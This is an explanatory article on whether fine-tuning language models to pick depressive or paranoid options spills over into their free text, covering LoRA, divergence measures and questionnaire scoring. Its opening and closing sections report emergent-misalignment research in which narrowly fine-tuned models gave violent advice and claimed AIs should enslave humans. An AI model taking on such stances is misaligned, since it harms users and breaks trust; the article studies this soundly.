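# Fine-tuning language models on depressed or paranoid choices: does it change their text in general?

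## What is a maladaptive decision pattern, and how can a language model be trained on one?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a small, chosen dataset. Developers use it to teach a model one task and usually expect its other behaviour to stay much the same. For example, a model might be fine-tuned only on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one question, a friend cancels plans at the last minute, and four numbered responses follow, some sensible and some withdrawn or self-blaming. The model learns to print only "3", the number of a self-blaming response. Later, somebody gives it the words "I feel" and lets it continue the sentence, with no scenario or options.

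A maladaptive decision pattern is a consistent tendency, across many situations, to withdraw, blame oneself or suspect others when another response would serve better. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) reported that a model that has learned such a pattern as a series of digits also writes differently when nobody asks it to choose. After "I feel", their model trained on depressive choices favoured "tired", while a comparison model trained on healthy choices favoured "grateful".

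The question became pressing after Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that even in conversations unrelated to code, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code gave violent advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that follows narrow harmful training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

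### How a model arrives at its next word

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. For example, after "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To produce a longer text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result. It can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or always pick the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

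The probabilities come from raw scores. For each token i the network computes a number zᵢ, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

P(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here x is the text so far, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "good", "tired" and "nothing", with logits of 2, 1 and 0 after "I feel", softmax would give them probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Raising only the logit of "tired" by 2 would increase its probability to 71 percent and reduce that of "good" to 26 percent, even though the logit of "good" stayed the same. Because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, cheerful words can become less likely just because the logits of gloomy ones rose. The distribution also contains information that a single text doesn't show. For example, a word's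 probability could rise from 1 to 20 percent and the word could still never appear under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

### What fine-tuning alters

A model acquires its general knowledge of language in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to improve its prediction of the next token over a vast body of text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, a stage Jurafsky and Martin describe as instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Alignment training usually follows. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers questions and carries out requests.

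Training on choices starts from such a model and repeats the supervised procedure with new pairs. The input is a scenario with its options, and the target is one digit. At each step the procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If the target is "3" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The procedure then shifts each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next examples. Milano and Marocco masked the scenario and the instructions, so only the digit counted towards the loss, and no training step rewarded the model for producing emotional words such as "tired" or "alone".

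However, the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The weights that change to make "3" more likely after a story about a cancelled evening also help determine the distribution after "I feel", and nothing in the loss keeps that second distribution fixed. Fine-tuning can therefore have side effects, though we can't tell from the arithmetic which ones to expect. When a user instead prompts a model to play a depressed person, the weights stay the same and only the context and the activity inside the network change, as Jurafsky and Martin explain for prompts in general. Removing the instruction restores the model's original behavior.

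Adjusting billions of weights is expensive, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with

W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 between them, less than one percent as many. Because W itself never changes, a user can also take the addition out again and recover the original model exactly.

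Even an addition this small can have a large or widespread effect, because BA acts on every prompt for as long as it is in place. Its low rank limits the form of the change more than how many prompts it affects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

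### Disorders as ways of choosing

The idea of training a model on depressive or paranoid *choices*, rather than prose, comes from computational psychiatry, which tries to describe in computational terms how the brain, its surroundings and mental symptoms relate to one another (Adams, Huys and Roiser, 2015, *Computational Psychiatry*). A central concept is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two people who face the same situation and want the same outcome can still act differently because they start from different expectations. In the Bayesian models common in this field, such a starting expectation is called a prior, and experience revises it.

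For depression, the relevant expectation is about whether one's actions will make a difference. The idea goes back to experiments on learned helplessness. One rat could switch off an electric shock by turning a wheel, while a second rat, yoked to the first, received the same shocks but could do nothabout them. The rats' treatment differed only in this control, but when both could later escape shocks by crossing to the other side of a box, the yoked rat failed to learn to do so.

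In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a prior in 279 people recruited online. In one task, a robber demands the evening's tips, and the participant can hand them over or pay a cost to fight and perhaps keep them. Each robber has a different, unknown chance of losing the fight. With 100 points at stake and a cost of 45, fighting gains points on average only if the chance of success exceeds 45 percent. Someone who expects to win six fights in ten will resist, while someone who expects to win three in ten will give in. The person who gives in learns nothing about the robber, because only a fight provides evidence, so a pessimistic prior can go uncorrected.

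In a second task, participants could let a failing factory machine break or try to repair it. A model with one prior for both tasks fit the choices better than a model with a separate prior for each, and the estimates were fairly stable among 101 people who returned about two weeks later. This is decent evidence that people have a general expectation about whether their actions work. The evidence for a link to depression is much weaker. The study measured positive mood in a general sample, not diagnosed illness, and the correlation with the prior was only 0.12 in the first round and close to zero in the second. The first-round correlation also fell just short of the usual threshold for significance once the researchers excluded three inattentive participants.

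An earlier, smaller test did include patients. In *Psychiatry* (2008), Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan had 15 people with major depression and 17 without choose among slot machines. From the choices alone, they estimated how much control each person assumed and how strongly rewards affected them. Using those two estimates, they classified 83 percent of the participants correctly but missed about three in ten patients. They conceded that their definition of control, roughly how predictable an action's outcome is, was too simple and chosen for mathematical convenience.

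In paranoia, the expectation is about other people. Barnby, Mehta and Moutoussis (2022), in *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia*, had 693 people play a game in which a partner repeatedly received ten points and either split them or kept them all. After each decision, participants rated how far the partner had meant to harm them and how far the partner had acted out of self-interest. Keeping the points fits either motive, so seeing a partner do it changes a person's prior belief only slightly. If hostile partners kept the points 90 percent of the time and harmless ones 60 percent, a person who first put the chance of hostility at 10 percent would raise it to 14 percent after one such act, and a person who started at 60 percent would raise it to 69 percent.

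In the model that fitted the ratings best, people with more paranoid thoughts had a stronger prior for harmful intent but not for self-interest. So the bias was specific to hostility rather than a low opinion of people in general. The association was modest, and nobody in the sample had a psychiatric diagnosis. People with more paranoid thoughts were also less certain how closely a partner's actions reflected the partner's intentions, which does not fully fit the view that paranoia is simply certainty.

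Psychiatry has not settled on these models. *Prior Expectations of Volatility Following Psychotherapy for Delusions* (Sheffield, Sloan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different account, in which people with persecutory delusions expect the whole world, including card decks, to keep changing. In its trial with 62 patients, that expectation weakened over eight weeks of therapy, but the decline did not track the improvement in delusions. Network theory starts from symptoms rather than choices. It treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that keep one another going, as when guilt brings on low mood, low mood brings on hopelessness, and hopelessness deepens the guilt. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this theory to language models. The word "maladaptive" also needs some care because, as *A primer on the use of computational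 modelling to investigate affective states* points out, a choice that looks poor in a laboratory task may serve a person well outside it.

Milano and Marocco adopted the descriptions of depression as pessimism about control and of paranoia as a strong prior for hostile intent, but their training data capture much less than the theory describes. Granwald and colleagues could estimate a prior because they varied the stakes, costs and odds and observed how people responded to the results. A written scenario with a self-blaming option has no odds or consequences. A model might learn to choose the right digit through something like an expectation of failure, or by picking the gloomiest sentence on the list, and the training loss would be the same either way. The terms "depression-trained model" and "paranoia-trained model" therefore describe the training data and don't imply that the model has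 an illness.

### What would count as a change in the model's text in general

The smallest possible effect is that the model picks the maladaptive option, as trained, in new scenarios written like the training ones. In near transfer, the model also changes on tasks that resemble the training. Spillover is a change on prompts unlike those used in training. Only spillover is relevant to the question about "I feel", but the other two outcomes are easily mistaken for it.

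The difference affects how to interpret results from psychological questionnaires. The Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire for people, offers graded statements for each symptom, and a language model can answer by number. If a depression-trained model picks the severe statements, it is again choosing gloomy options by number, so a high score could be only near transfer. An unfinished sentence such as "I feel", which researchers call a stem, has no numbered options, so the model's completion is better evidence of spillover.

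Domingues and colleagues set a stricter standard in their benchmark for emergent misalignment. They require both the prompt and the content of the answer to lie outside the training domain. If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, it has only learned what it was trained to do, and a request for malware is too close to the training data to test a model trained on insecure code. By that standard, completing "I feel" with "tired" is a borderline case, because the form of the prompt is new but the training was about low mood. Domingues and colleagues also measure whether the model has lost general ability or coherence, because a damaged model writes differently too. They compare it with a control model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts.

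It is also easy to confuse two ways of describing how far a shift extends. A shift is broad if it appears across many topics, such as work, money and friendship, and context-general if it appears across many kinds of prompt, from multiple choice to open conversation. A shift can have either property without the other. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences full of sinister figures such as 666, the models later gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but most often when the wording around the question imitated the format of the training data. Milano and Marocco's scenarios cover 20 areas of life but all use the same format.

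A finished model's weights do not change on their own, so the test of whether a shift lasts is whether it survives a long conversation or further training on something else. Milano and Marocco describe their shifts as "stable", by which they mostly mean similar across prompts. They leave open whether the shifts are stable in the long term and whether further fine-tuning could reverse them.

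## How were models trained to choose as a depressed or paranoid person might?

Milano and Marocco used everyday scenarios written by a language model, rather than decisions by real patients. A person in each scenario could respond well or badly, and the researchers fine-tuned two other models to pick the bad responses.

### The scenarios

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, wrote 1,000 examples about depression and 1,000 about paranoia, spread over 20 areas of life. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, lists the model at 20.9 billion parameters, with 3.6 billion active per token. It is small enough to run on a consumer device with 16 gigabytes of memory.

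The content came from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. For depression, the manual has nine symptoms, and a diagnosis requires five of them, including depressed mood or loss of interest, according to StatPearls' *Major Depressive Disorder* (2025), an entry in an online medical reference work. For paranoia, Milano and Marocco used the criteria for paranoid personality disorder, a long-standing pattern of distrust that clinicians distinguish from the delusions of schizophrenia. StatPearls (2026) lists seven signs of that disorder, of which a diagnosis requires four. The datasets cover most of both lists:

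| | Depression | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in the data | Depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; fatigue; worthlessness or guilt; indecisiveness; slowed or agitated movement | Suspecting others of exploitation, harm or deceit; doubting the loyalty of friends; reluctance to confide; reading threats or insults into harmless remarks; bearing grudges |
| Symptoms left out | Changes in appetite; disturbed sleep; suicidal thoughts | Perceiving attacks on one's character that others don't see; unfounded suspicion of a partner's infidelity |

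The manual lists indecisiveness under the same criterion as trouble thinking and concentrating, as the table of criteria in *Beyond the Heart* shows. The scenarios leave out sleep and appetite, perhaps because they are hard to turn into decisions. The Beck Depression Inventory includes questions about both, and about suicidal thoughts, so severe answers to those questions would go slightly beyond what the scenarios targeted.

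The two datasets also separate conditions that often occur together. StatPearls advises clinicians to check people with paranoid personality disorder for depression, and mentions long-running doubts about whether the disorder is a valid diagnosis. If the depression-trained and paranoia-trained models differ, that reflects how Milano and Marocco divided the data and is little evidence of how the two conditions relate in people.

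### One training item

Each item has a scenario, four numbered options and a target digit from 1 to 4. Two options are adaptive and two are maladaptive. The following item is an invented example of the format, except for the words "I'll just bring everyone down anyway", which come from the study's material.

> Friends from work have invited you to a birthday dinner on Friday. You have had a hard week. What do you do?
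>
> 1. Go for an hour and tell them you may leave early.
> 2. Stay home. I'll just bring everyone down anyway.
> 3. Ask a colleague whether you can travel there together.
> 4. Ignore the message and spend the evening in bed.
>
> Target: 2

A paranoia item might describe two colleagues who stop talking when you walk into the kitchen. The adaptive options could be to say hello or to assume they had finished talking. The maladaptive options could be to conclude that they were planning to get rid of you or to start keeping notes on what they say.

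Only the target digit counts towards the loss. Because each item has two maladaptive options but only one target, a model can learn to choose maladaptive options and still miss the target half the time. If nothing in the wording distinguishes the target from the other maladaptive option, the best the model can do is give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A lower training loss would mean that the model had found a finer difference between the two or had memorised individual items.

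If the maladaptive options usually came third and fourth, a model could also learn to answer "3" or "4" without using the text. Anyone repeating the experiment should shuffle the options in every item.

The model reads an instruction, the scenario and all four options, including the healthy ones, but training never rewards it for writing any of this text. The wording still matters, because the network predicts the digit by converting every word of the options into internal activations and combining them at the last position. The optimisation procedure traces the error back through this whole computation, so it can also adjust the weights that process a phrase such as "bring everyone down". The model therefore practises linking that phrase to its next output.

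Each target is one of four digits, so it carries at most two bits, and 1,000 targets carry at most 2,000 bits, the storage space of about 250 characters of plain text. That is probably too little to teach a model new vocabulary for low mood or suspicion. It seems more plausible that the training makes some of what the model already learned in pretraining more probable.

### Models and settings

Milano and Marocco fine-tuned two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. They have about 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading models of 2026. Using two model families makes it less likely that a result depends on one company's data or alignment training. But the models also differ in size, so the design can't show what causes any difference between their results.

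| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank (r) | 16 | Width of the two thin matrices |
| LoRA alpha (α) | 16 | Strength of the addition to the original weights |
| Precision of the frozen weights | 4 bits | Memory use |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | Size of each adjustment |
| Batch size | 8 | Number of items per adjustment |
| Epochs | 3 | Number of passes through the dataset |

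Alpha works as a volume control. In full, the LoRA formula is

W + (α/r)BA

and with both values at 16 the fraction equals 1, which leaves W + BA. Raising alpha to 32 would double the addition for the same two matrices.

Only the frozen original weights are stored at four-bit precision. For a model with 14 billion parameters, this reduces the memory those weights need from about 28 gigabytes to about 7. Rounding the weights to four bits slightly changes the model's probabilities even before fine-tuning, so a fair comparison between the fine-tuned and original models requires loading both at the same precision.

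With eight items per training step, one pass through the 1,000 items takes 125 steps, and three passes take 375. The procedure scores 3,000 digits in total, three for each item.

These are ordinary settings. Milano and Marocco used the Unsloth software library, whose *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* suggests a rank of 16 or 32, an alpha equal to the rank or twice as large, the same learning rate and one to three epochs. It suggests a batch size of 16, which would halve the number of steps. It also recommends adding thin matrices to all seven main weight matrices in each layer. On Llama-3-8B at rank 16, that comes to about 42 million trainable numbers, or half a percent of the model.

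The guide warns that a training loss below 0.2 probably means the model is memorising its data. When the answer is a single digit, a loss of 0.2 corresponds to giving the correct digit a probability of about 82 percent. A model that had learned a clear and consistent rule could reach a lower loss than that without memorising, so its accuracy on scenarios kept out of training is a better check.

An earlier cognitive science paper, *Centaur* (2024), used a similar method to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on human responses from psychology experiments. It also used frozen four-bit weights and LoRA, at rank 8, and computed the loss only on the responses. But its targets were people's actual responses, including inconsistent ones, whereas Milano and Marocco's targets are maladaptive in every item. Hardly anyone with depression chooses that uniformly, and the loss keeps falling as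 the probability of a healthy choice approaches zero. The training therefore pushes the model to make maladaptive choices more consistently than a typical patient would.

### The comparison models

The main comparison is with the adaptive-choice model, which Milano and Marocco fine-tuned to pick the healthy options. It also learned to answer scenarios with a digit, so the task format alone can't explain a difference between it and the models trained on depressed or paranoid choices.

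This comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the depressive training, though, because the two kinds of training shift the model in opposite directions. Suppose training on depressive choices triples the odds of "tired" against "grateful" after "I feel", and training on adaptive choices cuts them to a third. The two fine-tuned models then differ by a factor of nine, although each differs from the original by only a factor of three. To separate the two effects, a researcher also needs the original model's probabilities.

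Milano and Marocco added two controls and reported them for Qwen only. For the random-choice control, they trained the model to select responses uniformly at random. No rule predicts a random digit, so the best general strategy is to give each digit a probability of 0.25, and the average loss stays near 1.39 unless the model memorises the items. This control shows how much a model's text changes when it is trained to answer with digits but has no pattern to learn. It doesn't fully match the other training, where consistent targets make the adjustments add up. With random targets, an adjustment towards "1" on one item partly undoes an adjustment towards "4" on another.

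The generic-negative control does have consistent targets. The model learned to select negative responses that Milano and Marocco had not based on DSM-5 criteria. If a depression-trained model differs from this one, the difference could come from the depressive content of its training. How well the control isolates that content depends on what the negative responses contain. They can describe guilt or mistrust without being based on diagnostic criteria, and this control scored almost as high on the Beck inventory as the depression-trained model.

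They also instructed the unmodified Qwen model to act paranoid. Together, these models allow the experiment to test four predictions:

1. Training on choices changes the next-token distribution after stems that offer no choice.
2. It also changes the answers to psychological questionnaires that were not in the training data.
3. Depressive and paranoid choices lead to different profiles, not to the same general negativity.
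4. A fine-tuned model behaves differently from one that has only received an instruction to play the part.

These predictions are all about the model's outputs. Milano and Marocco interpret their results as a change in the model's "priors", but they infer this from those outputs and did not examine its internal activations.

### Thoughts among the options

Milano and Marocco describe their training as behavioural. They say the data were mainly actions, such as staying in bed instead of going to a party, and interpretations of events, such as "they are ignoring me". They did not explicitly train the models on feelings or internal monologues, so they regard the negative language the models later produced as spontaneous.

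The wording of the options makes this hard to accept in full. "I'll just bring everyone down anyway" is an internal monologue that gives a low opinion of oneself as the reason for staying home. A model trained to select this option is therefore trained on self-blame as well as withdrawal. The paranoia data are even less behavioural, since they contrast suspicious interpretations with trusting ones, and both are beliefs about other people.

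If the models later write more negative sentences, that shows only that learning to select such sentences by number was enough to make them more likely. It doesn't show whether learning to select bare acts would have the same effect. Researchers could test this fairly easily by cutting every option down to the act itself, such as "stay home" or "go to the dinner", and training again. If "tired" still became more likely after "I feel", the behavioural account would look much stronger. If the shift mostly vanished, the thoughts in the options were probably responsible for it.

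### The instruction to choose badly

A second complication is that Milano and Marocco explicitly instructed the model to select the maladaptive option during training. It is unclear how they worded the instruction, whether it named depression or paranoia, and what the adaptive-choice model received instead.

These details affect what the model had to learn. An instruction-tuned model can already follow many instructions, so if the prompt asks for the maladaptive option, the model may choose it from the start, and training then mostly strengthens its tendency to follow that request. With a neutral prompt, such as "reply with the number of your choice", the model can lower its loss only by becoming more likely to choose maladaptive options without being asked. Training with a neutral prompt seems closer to what Milano and Marocco mean by a changed prior.

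The adaptive-choice model raises a similar problem. If its prompt asked for the healthy option, both models were trained to follow instructions, and the two runs differed in their prompts as well as their targets. If its prompt also asked for the maladaptive option, the model was trained to disobey its prompt, which is different from being trained to cope well.

Including an explicit instruction during training can also limit how far the trained behaviour spreads to prompts that lack it. A replication should therefore train one version with the instruction and one with a neutral prompt, then test both without the instruction.

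### What the synthetic data leave out

Milano and Marocco warn that their dataset reflects the biases of the model that wrote it and may present simplified or stereotyped versions of the disorders. They acknowledge that no clinician validated the labels and that nobody measured whether independent raters would agree on them. They also expect the scenarios to lack the variety and context of real patient data.

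A later paper, *The Average Patient* (2026), makes the worry about stereotypes more concrete by comparing clinical questionnaires that 17 language models filled in as patients with those of real people who had the same total scores. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people. At fairly high scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine questions, at least 99 percent of the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47 to 62 percent of real people with the same totals. Under the rule of five symptoms out of nine, 227 different combinations of symptoms qualify for a diagnosis of depression. A single model trained on all six target symptoms at once resembles a composite of real patients more than any one of them.

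The explanation in *The Average Patient* seems to apply to writing scenarios as well as filling in questionnaires, although the tasks differ and the 17 models did not include gpt-oss-20b. Simulated patients can differ only because their prompts contain different information or because the model's sampling is random. If the prompts for the depression scenarios varied only in the area of life and the symptom, there were 20 × 6 = 120 different prompts, each used for about eight scenarios. Only random sampling would make those eight differ. More detailed source material might help. When a model put a real person's symptom profile into words, interviews with the simulated patients regained half to two thirds of the missing variation.

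Clinicians could also have reviewed the scenarios. For *TalkDep* (2025), two certified clinical psychologists who had not helped design the simulation rated 12 simulated patients with depression on realism and related qualities. The average rating was 3.92 out of 5, with somewhat lower ratings for the portrayal of symptoms than for the quality of the language. Such a review could catch mislabelled options, which are a particular risk for paranoia. According to the DSM, paranoid traits may be adaptive in a threatening environment, and a two-sentence scenario often can't show whether the environment is threatening. For example, colleagues who fall silent when you walk in may really have been talking about you. But expert ratings would probably not have revealed a lack of variety. *The Average Patient* also tested the personas from *TalkDep* and found that they still varied less than real people.

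OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The smaller model scored 40 to 43 percent on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, while the larger one scored 53 to 58 percent. This is only weak evidence about the scenarios, because giving sound medical answers is a different skill from describing how a depressed person behaves.

Milano and Marocco say they deliberately chose synthetic data, giving up clinical realism for experimental control. This is reasonable for testing whether narrow training spills over, since the choices need to be consistent but don't have to match those of patients. But generating the data with a program does not guarantee control. The same model wrote the adaptive and the maladaptive options, and the two kinds may differ in more than their content. Maladaptive options might, for instance, be longer or more often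 include a first-person thought. A fine-tuned model could use any such regularity to find the target, so a replication should compare the two kinds of options on length and wording before training.

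## How can a shift in open-ended text be measured?

Milano and Marocco tested their models mainly by comparing the probabilities of the next word in unfinished sentences and of the possible answers to psychological questionnaires. Neither test required the model to write a full sentence. Reading probabilities directly takes little compute and picks up changes too small to appear in any single text. But the numbers depend heavily on which tokens the calculation includes, and a large number can have a harmless explanation.

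### Unfinished sentences

The sentences come from the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a test that the psychologist Julian Rotter developed to assess people's personality and emotional adjustment. The person completes 40 stems, such as "I feel", in writing. A scorer rates each completed sentence for signs of conflict or unhappiness and adds up the ratings. Psychologists call this kind of test projective because the stems leave the content almost entirely open, so they take the completions as a clue to what is on the person's mind.

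Milano and Marocco used only the test's stems, not the rest of its procedure. They gave each model a stem and looked at the ten most likely next tokens. Their numerical comparisons are based on ten prompts. Nobody rated a finished sentence, so the results don't use the test's scoring rules or its norms for people.

One token can mislead. "Nothing" looks bleak after "I feel", but it may be the start of "nothing but joy". Other common continuations, such as "like" and "that", reveal no mood at all. To find out where such a token leads, a researcher can multiply the probabilities along the sentence, each one conditional on the words before it:

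P("nothing but joy") = P("nothing") × P("but" | "nothing") × P("joy" | "nothing but")

If "nothing" has a probability of 0.05 and "but" follows it a fifth of the time, sentences that may turn out cheerful account for 0.01 of the 0.05. Having the model write a few hundred complete sentences would serve the same purpose and also catch later reversals such as "I feel tired but happy".

It also matters whether a stem is given to the model in the chat format. An instruction-tuned model normally receives text as a user's message and writes a reply, so "I feel" might get "It sounds like you were cut off". Without the chat format, the model tends to continue the stem. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested whether models can distinguish human from AI writing, tested instruction-tuned models in both formats. A replication with stems should do the same, because a shift that appears only in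 raw text would affect few people who use the model as a chatbot.

### The distance between two distributions

To put a number on the difference between two models, Milano and Marocco used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two next-token distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

where the sum runs over the tokens. It is the average extra surprise, on a logarithmic scale, for someone who expects text from Q and gets text from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three words:

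| Next token | P (adaptive-choice model) | Q (depression-trained model) | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grateful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.659 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| sad | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.161 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.498 |

The KL divergence is about 0.50 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.59, so the order matters. KL divergence also has no upper limit and becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P sometimes produces.

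The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, M is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The two KL terms are 0.133 and 0.117, so the JSD is about 0.125. The JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum (ln 2, about 0.693) when no token has a positive probability in both.

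Neither measure depends on what the words mean. If the third word in the table were "great" instead of "sad", the KL divergence would still be 0.50 and the JSD 0.125. A high divergence therefore shows that training changed the distribution, but only the words themselves show whether the model became gloomier or more enthusiastic.

Milano and Marocco inspected the words and also split the KL divergence into the contributions of single tokens. They reported that the shift came mainly from rising probabilities for words such as "tired", "alone" and "threat". This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which puts the adaptive-choice model first. With that order, as the table shows, a token that gains probability makes a negative contribution, and the large positive contributions come from tokens that lose probability. They may have reversed the order for this step. The JSD suits such a breakdown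 better because no token can contribute less than zero. In the example, "sad" contributes 0.073 and "grateful" 0.052.

According to their methods section, they pooled the 1,000 most likely tokens of each model, out of vocabularies of well over 100,000, and applied softmax to those alone, so that the selected tokens' probabilities again added up to one. Their results section refers to the full vocabulary in one place and to the top 1,000 tokens in another. The restriction excludes very unlikely tokens, for which rounding errors can produce huge probability ratios, but it also hides any change in the selected tokens' total probability. If that total were 98 percent in one model and 90 percent in the other, rescaling both to 100 percent would discard a difference worth about 0.05 nats of KL divergence. This is probably a minor problem for stems, where a few hundred words usually account for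 nearly all the probability, and reporting the selected tokens' total would show whether it is.

### Questionnaires without written answers

The same rescaling has much larger effects on questionnaires, where the selection is down to a handful of tokens. Milano and Marocco numbered the statements in each item of the Beck Depression Inventory from 1 to 4 in order of severity. They ran the model up to the point where it had to answer and applied softmax to the valid answers alone. This is equivalent to taking the ordinary probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" and dividing each by their total. The score for an item is the sum for the severe answers. In this invented case, the model is unlikely to answer with a number at all:

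| Answer | Ordinary probability | Rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.80 |

The severe answers, 3 and 4, score 0.9, although 98 percent of the probability lies on other tokens. Most of that 98 percent might be on "I", the start of "I'm an AI and don't have moods".

Milano and Marocco regard this as a strength because the model cannot refuse. This is useful, since a refusal doesn't show which way the model would otherwise lean. But they also describe the score as a measure of certainty, and in the example the model will almost certainly not pick a number. A score of 0.9 means only that if the model answers with a valid number, it will pick a severe one nine times in ten.

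A simple safeguard is to report the total before rescaling. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), in which models rated depression item by item, calls this total the option mass and records it alongside the rescaled probabilities. *Represented but misread* excluded any condition in which a model put less than 30 percent of its probability on the two possible answers. That rule would exclude the case in the table, where the total was 2 percent.

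The safeguard matters most when comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. The depression-trained and adaptive-choice models were both trained to answer with a digit from 1 to 4, so they likely put nearly all their probability on those digits, but the original model may not. The same score could then describe a fine-tuned model's usual behaviour but a rare response from the original.

Higher numbers on the Beck inventory mean more severe symptoms, so a model that simply prefers higher numbers would look depressed. Researchers can check for this by reversing the order of the statements and averaging the results, as *Represented but misread* did with its two answers. A tokeniser may also treat "4" with and without a leading space as two different tokens, so researchers should add their probabilities together to avoid undercounting that answer.

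Finally, a divergence such as the JSD does not measure how far questionnaire answers moved along the scale. If a model always answers "1" and training moves half of the probability to "2", the JSD is the same as if that half had moved to "4". *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which examined how wording affects personality tests given to models, therefore used the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the probability moved multiplied by how far it moved, which gives 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Milano and Marocco's sum over severe answers reflects the direction of the shift, but it treats a 3 and a 4 alike.

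### First tokens and written answers

Reading only the first token is a quick way to get a model's answer, but it can fail because a model may begin with "Sure" and name its choice several words later. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. It compared the option letter most probable as the first token with the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2 percent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and in 13.3 percent for the 70-billion version. Refusals accounted for an important part of the mismatch, but not all. Even for the 70-billion model, the first-token method was unreliable when the prompt contained a sample answer, "Answer: C". It then picked C about 85 percent of the time, while the written answers were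 spread more evenly.

*Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than answers read from the first token. The two methods were about equally robust in the only model tested whose first token already matched its written answer.

Newer models still have this problem. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models simulate people's answers to political surveys by eight methods, producing 32 million responses. They checked whether an answer stayed the same when the options appeared in reverse order or with letters instead of full text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, answers read from first-token probabilities scored only slightly higher for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters (0.27) than for models with 7 to 8 billion (0.23). When software made the models generate one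 of the valid options, the larger models scored much higher than the smaller ones (0.74 versus 0.49).

The newest results are more favourable, at least for some models. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared first-token probabilities with the answers models gave when sampled repeatedly and found close agreement, but it limits that conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (October 2026), models rated general statements such as "birds fly". Qwen3-8B wrote down its most probable rating for 95 to 99 percent of the items, whereas OLMo did so for as few as 58 percent. Part of that gap arises because a model writes a number such as 85 token by token, so its first token need not begin the most probable number. The prompts for the two measurements also differed slightly for some models.

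The shortcut probably works well for Milano and Marocco's fine-tuned models on questionnaires, because training taught those models to answer with only a digit. It is riskier for the original models. This research doesn't show how much the first token after "I feel" indicates about the rest of the sentence, since a stem has no list of options to compare the token with. Sampling some written answers from each model would be an easy check for both kinds of test.

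### Judging whole answers

Researchers usually measure a shift in open-ended text by having another language model score whole answers. In Betley and colleagues' protocol for emergent misalignment, a judge model gives each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment, meaning that it endorses something like harm or deception, and at least 50 for coherence.

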